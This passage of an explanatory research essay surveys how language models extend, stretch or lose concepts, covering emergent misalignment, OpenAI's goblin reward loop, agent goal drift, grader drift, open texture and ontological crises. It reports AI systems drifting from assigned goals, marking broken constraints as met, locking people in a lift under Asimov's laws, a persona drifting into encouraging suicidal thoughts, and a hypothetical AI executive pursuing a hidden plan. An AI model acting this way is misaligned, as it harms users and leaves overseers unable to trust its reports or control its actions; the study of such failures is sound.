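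Soligo and colleagues' results are compatible with both views. If pretraining has left a model with a compact way to represent bad characters, a small adjustment is enough to reach one, and training will favour that over a rule with exceptions. Their penalty worked by discouraging changes in other fields, which is also what someone who thought of the problem purely in terms of distance would do. But their experiments used bad advice, and it is unclear whether training would favour the broad solution as readily on code, where Li and colleagues found much weaker spread.

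The bird names might distinguish between the accounts better than another dataset of bad advice, because safety training doesn't interfere with them. A question about the weather is presumably further from a list of birds than a question about owls is. If the model's answers became steadily more modern as questions moved further from birds, ordinary generalisation would explain most of the result. If the model recommended a telegraph as readily as it used an old name for an owl, a change in its character would describe the result better.

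## How do meanings shift through repeated training and long use?

Most of the experiments on emergent misalignment used a single round of fine-tuning. Commercial models go through many rounds, and what one model writes can become training data for the next, so a habit can grow over several releases before anyone looks for its cause. Behaviour can also change during a long task or conversation, without further training.

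### How the goblins spread

OpenAI first measured how often its models mentioned goblins in November 2025, after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Since that model's launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and the use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company was not especially alarmed. Mentions of these creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among people who had chosen the optional "Nerdy" personality.

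That personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Per response, it therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as everything else did:

$$\frac{0.667 / 0.025}{0.333 / 0.975} \approx 78.$$

Some of this came from the personality's instructions, which told the model to be playful with language. To see whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage a nerdy style tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without, so this proxy for playfulness favoured one kind of joke.

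This doesn't explain the remaining third of the mentions, which came from responses without the personality, where the reward had never applied. OpenAI therefore tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in each. If mentions of goblins had doubled from 10 to 20 in every thousand Nerdy responses, for example, they would also have roughly doubled in the others, from a much lower starting point. This is good evidence that training on one style changed responses in other styles. Something else could have raised both rates, so a second training run without the reward would be stronger evidence, but OpenAI did not report one.

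OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive verbal habit.
3. The habit becomes more common in what the model writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of that writing as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy the answers it is shown.
5. The model then produces the habit even more readily.

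A model trained on a fair sample of its own writing should mention goblins about as often as before, so reuse makes the habit grow only if something favours outputs that mention them. Suppose 1 per cent of outputs mention a goblin, and the reward makes those outputs twice as likely as others to enter the next training set. The odds of a goblin double each round, from 1 to 99 to 32 to 99 after five rounds, or about 24 per cent of outputs. Reuse can also separate an answer from the instructions that produced it, so that a joke written for the Nerdy personality becomes an example of how to answer anybody.

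A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. It did not say how much of the habit's later growth came from the fine-tuning examples and how much from the original reward.

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward that favoured creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. Goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking once the personality was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. For its coding tool, Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried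 to make it nerdy*, bans talk of goblins and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The habit is still in the model's weights, so this works only while the model follows the instruction.

### Agents that stray from their goal

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested how well agents keep applying an instruction over a long task. Each agent managed investments for a fictional firm and had a stated goal, such as minimising carbon emissions. The researchers then used emails and news articles to press it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to change. They measured drift as the fall in the share of its budget that the agent put into stocks that suited its stated goal, so a fall from 80 per cent without pressure to 60 per cent with it would score 0.2.

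When the instructions stated only that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Adding an instruction to completely ignore emissions removed most of the drift. In a harder version, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily, as a means, and to return to cutting emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal even after 64 rounds of seeking profit, which took more than 90,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads). GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. Agents were more likely to hold on to polluting stocks they already owned than to buy new ones.

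At the end, the researchers also asked each agent what its goal was. In the hardest version, which combined the temporary goal with pressure, GPT-4o mini usually named something close to profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini's answers look like a sign that its goal had changed, much like that of the game agent that kept collecting keys it no longer needed. But the model could also have inferred its goal from its recent trades.

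To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Drift was much lower in nearly every comparison, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, and drift increased with the amount of that text. They propose that agents copy the pattern of their earlier actions, though they call the evidence only suggestive. Another difficulty is that an agent that copies random text makes no trades, so it gets the highest possible drift score without having adopted another goal.

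More recent models mostly resist this kind of pressure but can still pick up a weaker agent's drift, as *Inherited Goal Drift* found in the same simulation. In one test, they took over from GPT-4o mini partway through. Most recognised the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

Some of this apparent drift came from an ambiguous instruction, at least for GPT-5-mini. The model had struggled to follow its goal consistently, but did so once the researchers specified that "the whole budget" included stocks the firm already held. Other models improved only slightly or not at all.

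### Forgotten, unapplied or reinterpreted?

Suppose a user asks for every answer in exactly three bullet points, and twelve messages later the model writes five. The model may no longer be able to state the rule, or it may be able to state it but fail to follow it. It may also have started to treat "three bullet points" as "a short list", which would be a change in the concept. Asking the model to restate the rule helps to distinguish the first case from the other two.

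Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested seven models 125 times each on whether they still followed a rule 3 to 12 turns into a conversation. They asked the models to restate the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, so that the question could not serve as a reminder. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still restate the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the result was similar without it, at 27 out of 32. These figures may be somewhat high, because answers that followed the rule but did the task badly also counted as failures.

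The average success rate changed little as conversations grew longer, from 90.9 per cent at turn 3 to 90.0 per cent at turn 12. Zhu and Yuan then extended some conversations to 50 turns with six of the models. The models could restate every rule about numbers but broke them in 5 of 24 cases, and all five failures involved counting something in their own answer. A model that miscounts its words has made a mistake in carrying out the rule, but may still have the right concept of the limit.

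*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested seven models on research proposals, in which a broken rule is easier to miss. The models received briefs with five to eight hard constraints, followed by requests such as "Make it more novel". With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, GPT-5.4 broke a constraint it could still restate in 7.9 per cent of runs, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 93.4 per cent. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the rates ranged from 42.1 to 98.7 per cent across models. Forgetting is a poor explanation, because the brief remained in the model's context throughout and even the longest conversation used only 6.3 per cent of the available space.

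The violation rates are uncertain, but pressure did raise them. Human raters who did not know how each proposal was produced found a violation in 7.7 per cent of those written in one go and 36.6 per cent of those written under pressure.

Some of Kruthof's results are what one would expect if the models had widened their concepts. Opus classified 91.1 per cent of the runs with a departure as stretching a constraint rather than plainly breaking it. The models also ended their proposals with a checklist of constraints, and they marked 223 of the 229 stretched or broken constraints on these lists as met. The checklists are weak evidence, however, because the models never flagged a problem with any constraint and may have been filling in a form without checking anything.

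Kruthof scored Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite after each turn and found that 42.1 per cent of its proposals already departed from a constraint at turn 1, before any pressure. The figure jumped to 78.9 per cent after the first request for changes and reached 86.8 per cent by turn 5. This timing doesn't suggest that the concept gradually lost its meaning. The model may have given the latest request priority. Somebody who asks for "one more component" might even be willing to exceed the original budget, although the brief does not allow it.

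Reminding the models of the brief did not eliminate the problem, which suggests that forgetting it was not the only cause. Rereading the brief twice during the conversation reduced the rate from 55.4 to 36.0 per cent for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4 to 92.1 per cent for Llama.

Forgetting seems more important in other settings. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) combined formatting rules with tasks such as maths problems. DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with a rule about how to end its answer dropped by 50 percentage points, while compliance with bans on commas or particular words barely changed. The rule about the ending matters only after the model has finished the maths, whereas a ban applies to every word it writes. Making the rule more prominent in the prompt helped.

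Reminders can also work well. In an example from *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025), a small Llama model exceeded its word limit as conflicting style requests accumulated, then complied again as soon as it was reminded. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) found that four open models rarely contradicted themselves after structured feedback, but increasingly violated earlier commitments as conversations went on. The paper calls this forgetting, though a model may violate a commitment it could still state.

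The evidence mostly shows models failing to apply rules they can still state, along with some forgetting. There is less evidence that the meaning of the rules changes. The clearest case of that is still the coding agents that turned "you don't need to keep asking me" into a general rule, because they wrote the wider version in their notes. A more direct test would be to have a model sort the same borderline cases at the start and end of a conversation. If it still classified five bullet points as a violation, its concept would be intact, even if it had just written five bullet points itself.

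### A character that depends on the last message

"Assistant" is a much looser concept than "three bullet points", and developers' examples can't specify how such a character would respond to every confession or philosophical challenge. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. The paper also cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B departed significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself.

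In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure how much a model is acting as the assistant. In three open models, they compared the average internal activity when the model answered as its usual self with the average when it played characters such as a bard, a ghost or a pirate. They call the direction between these two averages the Assistant Axis, and an answer's position along it indicates how close the model is to its usual role.

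They then had other AI models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in discussions of AI self-awareness. In one simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

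The user's latest message affects the model's character more than the length of the conversation does. The content of that message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the answer had moved from the previous one. A practical question should therefore return the model to the assistant character, even late in a strange conversation.

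There are two reasons not to rely on that too much. Lu and colleagues pooled messages on all four subjects, so some of the 53 to 77 per cent may only reflect the difference between coding questions and confessions. Users also build on what the model has just said, so a conversation can still move gradually towards messages that prompt the model to take on another character.

Answers near the assistant end of the axis very rarely led to harmful ones on the next turn, though distance from that end is not harmful in itself. A model playing an angel was about as far away as one playing a demon, but it was more willing to answer harmful questions as the demon. Keeping the model's activity from falling below its usual range on the axis cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering its scores on ordinary tests. This suggests that the measured shift helps to cause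 the bad behaviour.

### Graders who change their minds

A model can also appear to drift because the people grading it have changed their standards. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) calls this "criteria drift". In the study, nine developers graded a language model's attempts to extract names from tweets. Five wanted to add new criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria.

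Two of the developers had a rule that every extracted item should be a proper noun. After seeing how often the model broke it, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns, which moved the standard towards what the model was already doing. Another developer, by contrast, worked out what a rule should mean by considering whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet said "#Nike", and remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it". Grading more examples does not guarantee better judgement. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed people who assessed a chatbot over two rounds. They became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate, and often confused one criterion with another.

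Much larger-scale evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, call a tie or say that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month.

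The share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy prompts in English, so harder questions alone don't explain the increase. Among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points, so the arrival of harsher voters doesn't fully explain it either. (The researchers identified voters by network address, so a few "voters" may be several people sharing a connection.) People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere.

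Voters had become harder to satisfy, but they had not changed their minds about which model was better. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues explain this with a threshold $r$ that an answer must reach to be acceptable. If the two answers have quality $q_A$ and $q_B$, a voter rejects both when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r.$$

If two answers are worth 6 and 7, a voter with a threshold of 5 picks the second, while a voter with a threshold of 8 rejects both. The threshold changes which answers count as "acceptable", but the second is still better than the first. Reward models that learn from comparisons should therefore be less prone to this drift than systems trained on whether each answer was good enough.

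Individual judgements can also vary without moving in any particular direction. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Individual ratings were only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.586, where 1 is perfect. The researchers' weighting of originality, feasibility and other qualities stayed stable. The variation in ratings could largely be noise, so "drift" may be too strong a word for it.

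Even so, the change in people's ratings affected an AI system tuned to the first ratings. The system seemed to choose better ideas the second time, but the improvement disappeared when Zhang and colleagues corrected for how each person's rating of the repeated idea had changed.

When a model replaces human graders, the grading standard can still shift, because developers replace the model with new versions. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays. All five version changes in the study altered how harshly the models marked the essays, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A school that upgraded its grader could mistake such a change for a sudden decline in its students' writing. Correlation with human scores is a poor way to detect these shifts, since it ranged only from 0.47 to 0.56 across models whose average marks differed by as much as 219 points.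 Regrading the same 20 essays with each new version was enough to detect four of the five changes.

A model's grades can also depend on earlier grades, even when its weights stay the same. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) showed judges a randomly chosen score as if it were a real earlier evaluation, and found that it influenced the scores they gave. If developers train on grades from several versions or rounds of revision, the same essay can count as "good" in one part of the data and "fair" in another, even though the written criteria haven't changed.

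## What if the intended concept has no settled answer in a new case?

The developer was able to decide what a rule about names meant only after seeing "#Nike". In other cases, people look closely at something new and still do not know whether their own word covers it. An AI system that has to act on the word then has no intended answer to match, and it is unclear what would count as a wrong answer.

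### Giant cats and vehicles in the park

The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann described this problem in 1945 and called it "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, explain that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether the word applies. Waismann imagines finding an animal in the next room that looks and purrs like a cat, but later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. Nobody has ever needed to decide whether such an animal is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, so the way people use "cat" doesn't determine the answer.

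Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. "Gold" seems precise because chemists can test for it, but it still has open texture. The tests don't settle whether a substance is gold if it passes all of them and also emits a new kind of radiation. Chemists can't write a rule for such cases in advance because they don't know where the gaps will be.

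The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives a less exotic example, the word "mother." Adoption and step-parents aside, people could once assume that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and raised it. Medical technology can now divide these roles among three women, and it is fruitless to ask which of them is the "real" mother. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often appears when a background assumption like this fails. The problem resembles that of the classifier trained only on cows on grass, except that here the people who taught the word had never needed to separate the features either.

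Many philosophers make an exception for natural kinds such as gold. On Hilary Putnam's account, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the usual samples, so future chemists would discover whether the radioactive substance is gold. Shapiro and Roberts reply that people also classify things for purposes other than science. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* makes another criticism, that Waismann does not satisfactorily separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The distinction matters here because people might be unsure what to call the giant creature even if there were a right answer.

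The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into the theory of law with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but *Speaking of Language* (2026) asks whether it also covers skateboards, wheelchairs and ambulances. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Hart on two handicaps that anyone trying to regulate the future faces, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The council that banned vehicles may not have foreseen electric scooters, and it may never have decided how much quiet it would give up to let more people enjoy the park. Even a complete record of its members' thoughts would then not settle whether scooters are banned. Hart held that courts in such cases must balance competing interests.

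Considering a rule's purpose settles some of these cases, and language models can do this to some extent. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) found that both a rule's text and its purpose influenced models' judgements about whether someone had broken it, as they do for people. A model could therefore use the rule's purpose to conclude that an ambulance should be allowed in. The purpose helps less with the scooter if the council never decided what it wanted.

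### When the picture of the world changes

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong studies what happens to a concept when people or AI systems move from one picture of the world to another. When the concept breaks down, he calls it "model splintering", where a "model" is a picture of how the world works and not necessarily a neural network. *Concept Extrapolation*, which he co-wrote, uses the example of death. Doctors once defined death as the heart stopping, and a police AI with that definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. The definition had worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always went together. Medical advances separated them, and doctors now generally define death by the state of the brain.

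When model splintering invalidates a goal, preference or reward function, the paper calls the result "value splintering". The remedy is concept extrapolation, called value extrapolation when the concept is a goal or preference, which should preserve as much of the old meaning as possible.

A little mathematics shows when an extrapolation is unique. Armstrong represents a model as

$$M = \{F, E, Q\},$$

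where $F$ is the set of features the model describes, $E$ the set of situations in which it holds, and $Q$ the probabilities that connect the features. A more detailed model $M^*$ includes further features. Let $q$ turn a situation $e$ in the new model into its old description, by leaving out the extra detail. If $R$ is the original reward, an extension $R^*$ has to satisfy

$$R^*(e) = R(q(e))$$

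in the situations the old model covered. Elsewhere, this condition says nothing.

Now suppose that an AI's reward depends on the number of deaths in a hospital. Let $H$ be the number of patients whose hearts have stopped and $B$ the number whose brains have died. In the old world the two are always equal, so

$$\alpha H + (1 - \alpha) B$$

gives the right count for every value of $\alpha$. Add five transplant patients with stopped hearts and living brains to 100 patients who are dead by both tests, and the formula gives $100 + 5\alpha$. Counting hearts gives 105, counting brains gives 100, and mixtures give other numbers. The concept has splintered because reasonable extensions now disagree. If medicine had only added a new measurement, such as body temperature, and hearts and brains still failed together, all these extensions would agree and the new detail would be harmless.

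The word "reasonable" is important because anyone can invent an extension in the style of "grue" that fits the old cases and flips in the new ones. Daniel Filan raises this objection in an interview, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, reaches a new length almost every day. Any concept could reverse its meaning at tomorrow's length, so Filan asks whether concepts are always splintering. Armstrong says they are, but that one should ignore such flips unless there is some evidence for them. He also concedes that we use human judgement to tell which new features are relevant. The formalism can therefore identify a disagreement between extensions, but people still have to decide which extensions deserve consideration.

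Physics supplies Armstrong's clearest cases. In Newton's theory, an object's mass equals its momentum divided by its velocity, and it stays the same however fast the object moves. In special relativity, momentum is

$$p = \gamma m v, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. At 80 per cent of that speed, $\gamma$ is 5/3. If an object has a mass of 3 kg at rest, the quantity that stays the same is still 3 kg, but momentum divided by velocity is now 5 kg. At the speed of a train the difference is far too small to notice, so Newton had no reason to choose between them.

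Physicists now mostly use "mass" to mean the unchanging quantity. Armstrong told Filan that old concepts in physics tend to have a single clear successor, though he allowed that physicists may have discarded other possible successors. Mass looks like such a case. "Temperature" still has two successors, one in physics and one in the study of how hot things feel to people.

Concepts such as equality are harder still. Armstrong considers the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women a successful extrapolation, though it went well beyond what the original writers intended. But he thinks people starting again from the same feelings about fairness might have arrived at something quite unlike modern legal equality.

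### The chief executive and the teddy bears

In Armstrong's *Beyond the human training distribution*, a company trains an AI chief executive on examples of good and bad business decisions and the resulting changes in share price. The AI avoids obvious failures, such as hacking the stock ticker, but it has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, to serve as assistants and companions. Shareholders receive prototypes at the annual meeting. The public is appalled, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good.

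As the AI planned from the start, the shareholders now own the only teddies in existence, which are good listeners and manage their owners' social media accounts so well that the owners gain popularity and status.

The plan splinters "value to shareholders", because share price and benefit to shareholders moved together in training and now move in opposite directions. Armstrong thinks this part is manageable, since one can try to estimate what the teddies are worth to their owners and compare it with the money they lost. The morality of making the teddies is harder to judge. People can compare them to pets, to servants or to medical uses of human tissue, and each comparison suggests a different answer. Armstrong says he could judge it either way depending on the details, and that a person's verdict may depend on which analogy comes to mind first.

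If the same shareholder would approve after thinking of pets and object after thinking of servants, there may be no single answer to what she would endorse, which is a problem for the idea of an intended meaning. More examples from her would not settle the question, because her answers would depend on the order in which she thought of things. Armstrong finds some reassurance in the fact that people's answers in such cases, though they vary, are rarely disastrous. For example, hardly anyone concludes that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do.

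An AI that finds several reasonable extensions of a concept could look for a plan that does fairly well on all of them. Armstrong mentions, for example, adding the logarithms of the scores, which gives less weight to each further gain. Suppose plan A scores 100 on one reading of the goal and 1 on another, while plan B scores 40 on both. Adding the scores favours A by 101 to 80, but adding their natural logarithms favours B by about 7.4 to 4.6. With this approach, the AI probably wouldn't make the teddies, since an ordinary profitable product is acceptable on nearly every view.

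Filan pointed out that the method fails when two readings are exact opposites, because every gain on one is then a loss on the other. Armstrong agrees and describes the method as a placeholder. The method also depends on how one scores each reading, and the people who disagree about the teddies may disagree about the scoring too.

### When the goal's terms disappear

Sometimes a new model does not contain the old concept. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, using "ontology" to mean the agent's model of its environment. The agent cannot plan until it has translated its goal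 into the terms of the new model.

Defining the goal by the agent's own sensor readings would keep it defined through any change of model, but de Blanc rejects this because people care about the temperature of the room, not the number on the thermometer. A reward signal is only a proxy, and the agent may learn to manipulate it.

He proposes a map $\phi$ from the new model back to the old one. For each new state $s'$, it gives the probability that $s'$ corresponds to each old state $s$. The value of a new state is then an average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

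$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s).$$

De Blanc finds the map by comparing the two models' predictions. If the agent translates its present state into the old model, predicts the effect of a move there, and translates the result back, it should closely match the new model's prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict similar sensor readings. A program adjusts $\phi$ and a reverse map to make the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence, as small as it can.

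De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it believes has four squares. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with the same end of the old corridor, the second square with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The right-hand end therefore has a value of 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect.

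However, the original goal square was both "the right-hand end" and "three steps from the left-hand end", which are different squares in the longer corridor. The map matches the goal to the right-hand end because the agent sees the same thing there and has the same wall to its right. If the designers had wanted the agent three steps from a heater at the left, that would be the wrong square, and comparing the two models' predictions would not reveal the error. The method preserves a state's role in the model, but somebody may have valued that state for a reason the model doesn't include.

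De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the calculation becomes impractical for large ones. He notes that people also face ontological crises and suggests studying how they reinterpret their values.

### How models read written principles

AI systems can change the conditions in which a principle made sense. *The Specification Trap* (2025) considers a system trained to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. Once AI systems can give clear explanations that do not reflect how they reached their answers, "transparent" could mean either clear or faithful. "Consent" could similarly mean either explicit approval or a choice free of manipulation. The paper argues that retraining on new human preferences does not solve the problem, because people express those preferences in the old vocabulary. That seems too pessimistic,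 since developers can ask raters which meaning they want once somebody has noticed the ambiguity. Until then, the ratings will probably mix the two meanings.

Much of the ambiguity in written principles arises without any change in the world. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let humans come to harm. A deadly virus was spreading outside, and a couple who seemed not to know about it asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. Later it let them out, reasoning that keeping them there would do more harm than good.

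The same researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude. Five open models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85 per cent of conversations.

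This figure sounds more extreme than it is, because a single dissenter is enough to break unanimity. If five independent judges each found compliance 70 per cent of the time, they would fail to be unanimous in about 83 per cent of cases. Many of the disagreements may also have had little to do with values. Two models could agree completely about what benefits humanity and still disagree about whether a soup recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit.

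He and colleagues reduced the disagreement in two ways. First, they told the models how to read a rule, using principles that courts apply to statutes, such as keeping narrowly to the text or following its broad purpose. On the five most disputed rules, models without this guidance disagreed the most or nearly the most. Second, they rewrote the rule. To measure the effect, they had a single model judge each case under 12 reading strategies and scored the disagreement among its judgments from 0 (unanimity) to 1 (an even split). When they changed a duty to "discourage and oppose" torture into a duty not to "promote or condone" it, average disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

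The soup recipe again suggests why. It does nothing to oppose torture, so it breaks the original rule if read literally, but it clearly complies with the revised one. The revision is clearer but also requires less, since a neutral essay about torture might satisfy it. Most of the seven reviewers did not think the change substantially altered the rule's meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee a match with what the rule's writers intended.

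Principles can also conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a trade-off between two values, and compared the responses of twelve models. In over 70,000 cases, the responses differed substantially across most of the models. The researchers then had three models check OpenAI's responses against the company's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. Pairs of evaluators agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of responses. Evaluators that flagged responses at the same rates would have agreed a little over half the time by chance.

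OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet disagreed about whether one response, a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at a parent's request, met the requirement to be accurate. o3 judged that it did because it contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it didn't because it left out established theories. The people who wrote the rule could settle this by adding a sentence about omissions, if they know which answer they want.

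A clearer definition may not help when two clear rules conflict. Under the Model Spec, models should assume good intentions and also avoid giving out dangerous information, so for some requests, no response may satisfy both rules. The evaluators found fault with all five OpenAI models in 9.7 per cent of the scenarios where their responses differed most, compared with 0.7 per cent of those where they differed least. When very different responses all fail, the rules are a likely cause, although some of these scenarios may have been harder.

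Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, object to treating disagreement as noise. A term such as "harmful" or "biased" can have several legitimate readings. They call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one and bypasses the discussion through which people would normally decide what the term means. They mention an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to screen its library for books depicting "sex acts" after a law prohibited such books. The Bible is a borderline case, but a "yes" or "no" from the model hides the ambiguity.

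Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the 85 per cent figure as a sign that reasonable people could disagree about humanity's benefit. The soup problem makes the figure weak evidence for that, but their broader argument does not depend on it. They would have been more worried if all five models had agreed, since agreement could make it seem that only one reading was possible. They accept that models often have to choose a reading to be useful, but object when the choice does harm, for instance by presenting a value judgement as a neutral fact.

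### When does a disputed answer count as drift?

Whether a model has drifted in these cases depends on what kind of answer one thinks they have.

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases usually have a right answer. Several rules may fit the past decisions equally well, as Caputo notes of one of Dworkin's examples, but the judge should look for the one that makes the best moral sense of the law as a whole. In Putnam's view of gold, too, the answer exists before anyone finds it. If this is correct, a model can drift even when every human grader agrees with it, because the graders may be wrong too. It could also be right when it departs from all of them. In practice, developers have no independent way to check a model's answer against the right one.

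Armstrong hopes for an extension within a family of adequate ones, and does not think there is a "true essence of human value" to find. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also think that several readings can be legitimate. On this view, a model has not drifted whether it counts the home-school curriculum as accurate or inaccurate, but it has drifted if it counts a curriculum full of invented facts as accurate. Developers would need to measure drift against the whole range of acceptable answers, because a test with one correct label per question would misclassify some acceptable answers as drift. A model that switches between readings from one user to the next could still be at fault, but for inconsistency rather than drift, since each answer alone might be fine.

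Hart holds that when the rules leave a case open, someone with the authority to decide it must do so. Shapiro and Roberts describe how a community of speakers can make such a decision about a word by ruling the new case in or out, letting the word have two meanings, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother". Before the decision, a model has no settled meaning to drift from, though it can overstep by making a decision that belongs to someone else. If the decision changes the intended meaning, a model that keeps its old reading has drifted, as with a classifier that still calls Pluto a planet.

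Anyone who takes this view has to say who decides. A user can say what "short" means in her own request, and a developer can settle an unclear phrase in its own principles, but neither has the standing to decide what an Iowa statute prohibits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that when officials rely on a model for such questions, authority passes to the companies that design and deploy the model and away from people who have to justify their interpretations.

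The three views may suit different cases. Chemists may discover what a strange metal is, while a council has to choose whether to admit scooters. When an AI acts on its own interpretation of a concept, the timing of the decision can matter as much as who makes it. In Armstrong's story, the government bans the teddy bears only after the shareholders have theirs, and the ban is part of what makes the bears valuable.

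## Can anyone predict how a model will extend a concept?

The government in Armstrong's story could have banned the teddy bears in time if somebody had foreseen that the AI would make them. Experts failed at this kind of forecast in a preregistered survey, where they did not predict that fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data would make it misbehave so broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues treat this failure as a sign of how poorly anyone understands the inductive biases of language models.

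A single surprise is weak evidence about forecasting in general. Emergent misalignment became famous partly because nobody expected it, and expected results get less attention. A fairer test uses many cases, including unsurprising ones. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), for example, scores forecasters on 426 cases, each combining a model, a set of training data and a kind of misbehaviour that might emerge.

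### Raising one trait and measuring the others

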